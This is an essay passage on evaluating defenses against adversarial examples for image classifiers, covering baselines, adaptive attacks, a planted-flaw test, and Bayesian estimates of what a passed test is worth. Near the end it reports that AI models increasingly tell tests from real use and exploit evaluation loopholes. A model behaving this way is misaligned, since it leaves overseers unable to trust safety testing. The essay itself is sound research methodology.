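One defense that Carlini and Wagner tested shows why the choice of baseline matters. Bhagoji and colleagues tried to protect an MNIST classifier by letting it use only the first few principal components of each image, the patterns along which digits vary most. Of the 26 versions Carlini and Wagner trained, the best kept 25 components, and fooling it took a change nearly three times as large as fooling the version that kept all 784.

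The defense scrambles the arrangement of the pixels, so it needs an older kind of network that ignores which pixels are neighbours. Almost any standard convolutional network with no defense was more accurate than the defended network and harder to fool. When Carlini and Wagner projected the images back into pixels so that a convolutional network could use them, the defense added nothing.

A good baseline can also exploit the dataset. For MNIST, it could be a rule that rejects any image whose border isn't black, or one that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. If such a rule does as well as an elaborate method, the benchmark result isn't evidence for the idea behind that method.

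The second dataset should remove whatever the trivial rule exploits, so another set of centred digits on a black background wouldn't help much. Carlini and Wagner found that defenses tested only on MNIST typically failed on CIFAR-10. They no longer produced an accurate classifier, couldn't detect even FGSM, or were weaker than the other defenses in the study.

Good results on two small datasets may not carry over to a larger one. One version of logit pairing matched or beat adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but fell far behind it on Tiny ImageNet. Even a trend across three scales may not continue at a fourth.

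### Outside attackers and enough computation

Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, which researchers keep back until they have finished building a model. However, in the slides for his talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini warns that a "hold out" set is not an adaptive attack. A standard attack kept back until the end is new to the defense, but it still makes no use of how the defense works.

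Designers should try to write the adaptive attack themselves, although they are badly placed to do it. Carlini and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is yourself, and they ask designers to switch from building the defense to trying as hard as they can to show that it fails. Outsiders don't have to make that switch, but there were few of them in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues counted about one re-evaluation paper for every ten that proposed a defense.

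Outsiders can test a defense much faster when its code is released. In the ICLR study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release the trained model that produced the published results. Without it, outsiders may be unable to test a published figure, as Engstrom and colleagues found with logit pairing.

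The attack's computation is the easiest item to check. If doubling the number of attack steps lowers accuracy, the original attack used too few. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that required a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Evaluators should also double the number of restarts, because extra starting points caused most of the accuracy loss in the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing.

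However, accuracy that stops falling may only mean that the attack is stuck, as PGD was on the classifier that rounds its one pixel.

### Can the attack find a flaw that is known to exist?

Carlini and colleagues had suggested trying any new attack on a deliberately broken model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this into a way to test the evaluation of a particular defense. They compare a defense paper to a mathematical proof, which a referee can reject by finding a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false. But critics of a defense had been expected to break it.

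Their test works on one image at a time:

1. Make 999 random variants of the image that lie inside the budget, and one more at its very edge, with every pixel changed by the full amount.
2. Run the original and all the variants through the defended network, but stop before the last layer and record the values there.
3. Train a new last layer that gives only two answers, A for the original and the 999 inner variants and B for the variant at the edge. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
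4. Run the designers' own attack on this modified network, starting from the original image. The attack succeeds if it finds any allowed change that gets the answer B.

If $\phi(x)$ stands for the values just before the last layer, the modified network answers B when

$$w\cdot\phi(x) + b > 0,$$

where training sets only $w$ and $b$. The edge variant gets the answer B and is within the budget, so an adversarial example certainly exists. The rest of the network is as its designers built it, so whatever hinders the attack on the real defense will probably hinder it here too. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its outputs cover the same range as the original logits. Otherwise, the new layer might accidentally repair a defense that worked by making the logits enormous, as distillation did.

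The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an evaluation needs 95% to pass. If a purely random search finds the flaw about as often as the attack does, the test was too easy to be informative. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary between A and B closer to the planted example, but if it becomes too hard, even a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack passes, then comparing the attack with random search.

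An attack used to evaluate a detector needs two tests. In the first, the planted example must get past the detector. In the second, the attack must instead find an example that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it, including the one for thermometer encoding. Nobody had previously broken two of those eleven defenses, so for those two the result was a real prediction.

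The first was a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found the planted flaw only 4% of the time. The cause was in the code, where some of the network's internal statistics kept changing while the attack ran. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 increased the rate to 100%. The corrected attack also reduced the defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests because it ignored the detector. A new attack scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

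Two faulty evaluations still passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the designers had set it to move away from the label the network predicted instead of the correct label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't expose this mistake because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

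The opposite error also occurred, with four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses scoring below 95%. Their successes still count, because an adversarial example is valid however it was found. A low score matters when an attack fails to find one. All thirteen defenses were much weaker than claimed, so the study can't show how often the evaluation of a sound defense would pass.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) offers a complementary check that doesn't modify the defense. Its six measures monitor a gradient attack and automatically flag known ways the attack can fail, such as vanishing gradients.

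The planted-flaw test suits networks with an ordinary last layer. A classifier such as ABS, which compares the output of ten generative models, would need a different version. But the same approach applies to any safety method whose main evidence is a search that found no problem. Researchers can build a copy of the system with a known fault and check whether their search finds it. If the search misses the fault, its clean result on the real system means very little. Even if it finds the fault, the real system may still have natural faults that are harder to find.

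### Four methods under these checks

| Method | Check that would have caught the error | What it shows | Check that would have misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA detector | Trivial baseline | Testing whether the border is black would probably work about as well | A second dataset, since the designers also reported success on CIFAR-10, using weak attacks |
| Thermometer encoding | Planted flaw or outside attack | The original attack misses known flaws; a better one cuts accuracy from 80% to 30% | More datasets, since the designers used four |
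| Adversarial logit pairing | Enough attack computation | Accuracy of the released model falls when the steps go from 20 to 100 | A harder dataset, since the reported gain was largest on ImageNet |
| PGD adversarial training | None needed for the main claim | Outside attacks lower CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 47% to 44% | Early success on ImageNet, which it didn't have |

Testing on a harder dataset would have been misleading in all four cases, although it is probably the first thing most people would ask for. In the first three, the designers did test on a harder dataset, but they used a weak attack, which makes a defense look stronger than it is, whatever the dataset.

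Adversarial training shows that an overly strict standard can exclude a good method. In early 2018, its record on ImageNet was poor. Athalye and colleagues listed the difficulty of using it at that scale among their reservations, and it scored far below logit pairing in tests by Kannan and colleagues. If researchers had required a defense to work on ImageNet before taking it seriously, they would have rejected adversarial training, which now leads the ImageNet rankings. They would also have accepted logit pairing, along with random resizing and input transformations, which had both reported good ImageNet results from the start.

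Nine months later, Xie and colleagues trained robust ImageNet networks with far more computation. Although nobody could have been sure of this in advance, there was already reason to think the method's failure on ImageNet was different from that of a detector that checks for black borders. The method's CIFAR-10 result had survived outside attacks, and the early ImageNet attempts had used either weak attacks or much less computation.

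### What is a passed test worth?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who runs the test. The numbers are invented. Call a defense sound if it is about as robust as its designers claim, and suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposed defenses are. Sound defenses pass a test 95% of the time, and unsound ones pass their designers' own tests 90% of the time. If $p$ is the share of sound defenses, $s$ is the rate at which they pass and $u$ is the rate at which unsound ones pass, Bayes' rule gives

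$$\Pr(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,u} = \frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.81} \approx 10.5\%.$$

Before the test, the chance was 10%, so a pass has told us almost nothing. Now suppose an outside attack lets through only 10% of unsound defenses:

| Test | Sound defenses that pass | Unsound defenses that pass | Chance that a passing defense is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' own tests | 95 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10.5% |
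| One outside attack | 95 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 51% |
| Two unrelated outside attacks | 90 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 91% |
| Two similar outside attacks | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% |

In the last row, the second attacker uses much the same methods as the first and catches only half of the unsound defenses that the first one missed. A second attacker therefore helps much more if it uses different methods.

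Nearly all the improvement comes from catching unsound defenses. If every sound defense passed its designers' tests, instead of 95% of them, the first result would rise only from 10.5% to 11%. The designers' tests may be even less informative in practice, because few people publish a defense that failed its own tests. If every published defense has passed, readers can't use a pass to distinguish the sound ones from the unsound ones.

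The share of proposed defenses that are sound matters too. If it is 2%, a defense that passes one outside attack has a 16% chance of being sound, and if it is 30%, the chance is 80%. Nobody knows the real share, but even a good test leaves plenty of doubt when few proposals are sound.

The planted-flaw test missed two of the thirteen faulty evaluations, or about 15%. If that rate held generally, 95% of sound defenses passed, and about one in ten defenses tested were sound, a defense that passed would have about a 41% chance of being sound. This estimate is generous, since the sample is small and the researchers already knew that most of it was broken. But it suggests that designers could get much of the benefit of an outside attack by running the test themselves first.

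### Studying a method and relying on it

A 10% chance that a method is sound can justify a larger study, but it is far too low to justify relying on the method as a safeguard. Suppose the study costs one unit and finding a sound method is worth 50. The study is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Now suppose a company relies on the method, and an unsound one would do 20 times as much harm as a sound one would do good. Relying on it makes sense only if the chance that it is sound is above 20/21, or about 95%. In the example, the designers' own tests are enough to justify the study, but even surviving two unrelated outside attacks doesn't quite justify relying on the method.

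The evidence required for further study should take little effort and computing to produce, and designers should be able to collect most of it themselves. They need a precise claim, a result better than a trivial baseline, and an attack that has run to completion and can find a planted flaw. Zimmermann and colleagues used about 2,500 hours of GPU time for all their experiments on thirteen defenses. Language-model agents might soon add a crude outside attack with little extra effort. Success on the hardest dataset shouldn't be a condition at this stage, because the larger study is meant to find out whether the method scales.

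Before anyone relies on a method, outsiders should attack the complete system at the size people will use. A result from a smaller version can't replace that test. The attackers also shouldn't have to stay within limits chosen for researchers' convenience. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing any defense that is claimed to work in general against rotations, common image corruptions and random noise, and they warn designers not to train on these tests.

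A sound method may still be too weak to rely on. The main claim of Mądry and colleagues about CIFAR-10 held up well, yet attacks within the perturbation limit still fool their network on more than half of all images. In his talk, Carlini compares this standard with those of other fields, using figures he credits to David Evans. Designers of encryption expect an attack to succeed with a probability of $2^{-128}$ and consider the system broken if an attack reaches $2^{-127}$. For the security of computer systems, the corresponding figures are $2^{-32}$ and $2^{-20}$. Machine learning researchers accept a defense that fails half the time and call it broken when it fails every time. The figures are partly a joke, but nobody should use a defense of that quality as the only safeguard against something serious.

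Testing before release also has limits that better attacks can't remove. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable safety testing before deployment has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. Researchers misjudged image classifiers for years even though a classifier can do neither of these things and applies the same calculation to a picture in a laboratory as in a product.

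*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the same review's finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world. According to the post, governments and experts increasingly agree that this gap exists and needs to be closed quickly.

Bengio and colleagues describe two practices relevant to deciding whether to rely on a method. Field-testing measures how a system performs under real operating conditions, and some researchers recommend it alongside tests of the model itself. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A safety case for an image defense would have to explain why a real attacker would keep within 8/255 of the original picture, which most of the papers in this history never had to do.

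Neither practice has much of a track record with advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well risk-management practices work in the real world is still limited, partly because developers and users don't report or monitor incidents consistently. They add that problems are hard to fix after deployment because a fix disrupts operations, and that one fault can spread to every product built on the same model. A company that relies on a new safeguard therefore needs a way to notice when it fails, and a second safeguard to rely on while it repairs the first.
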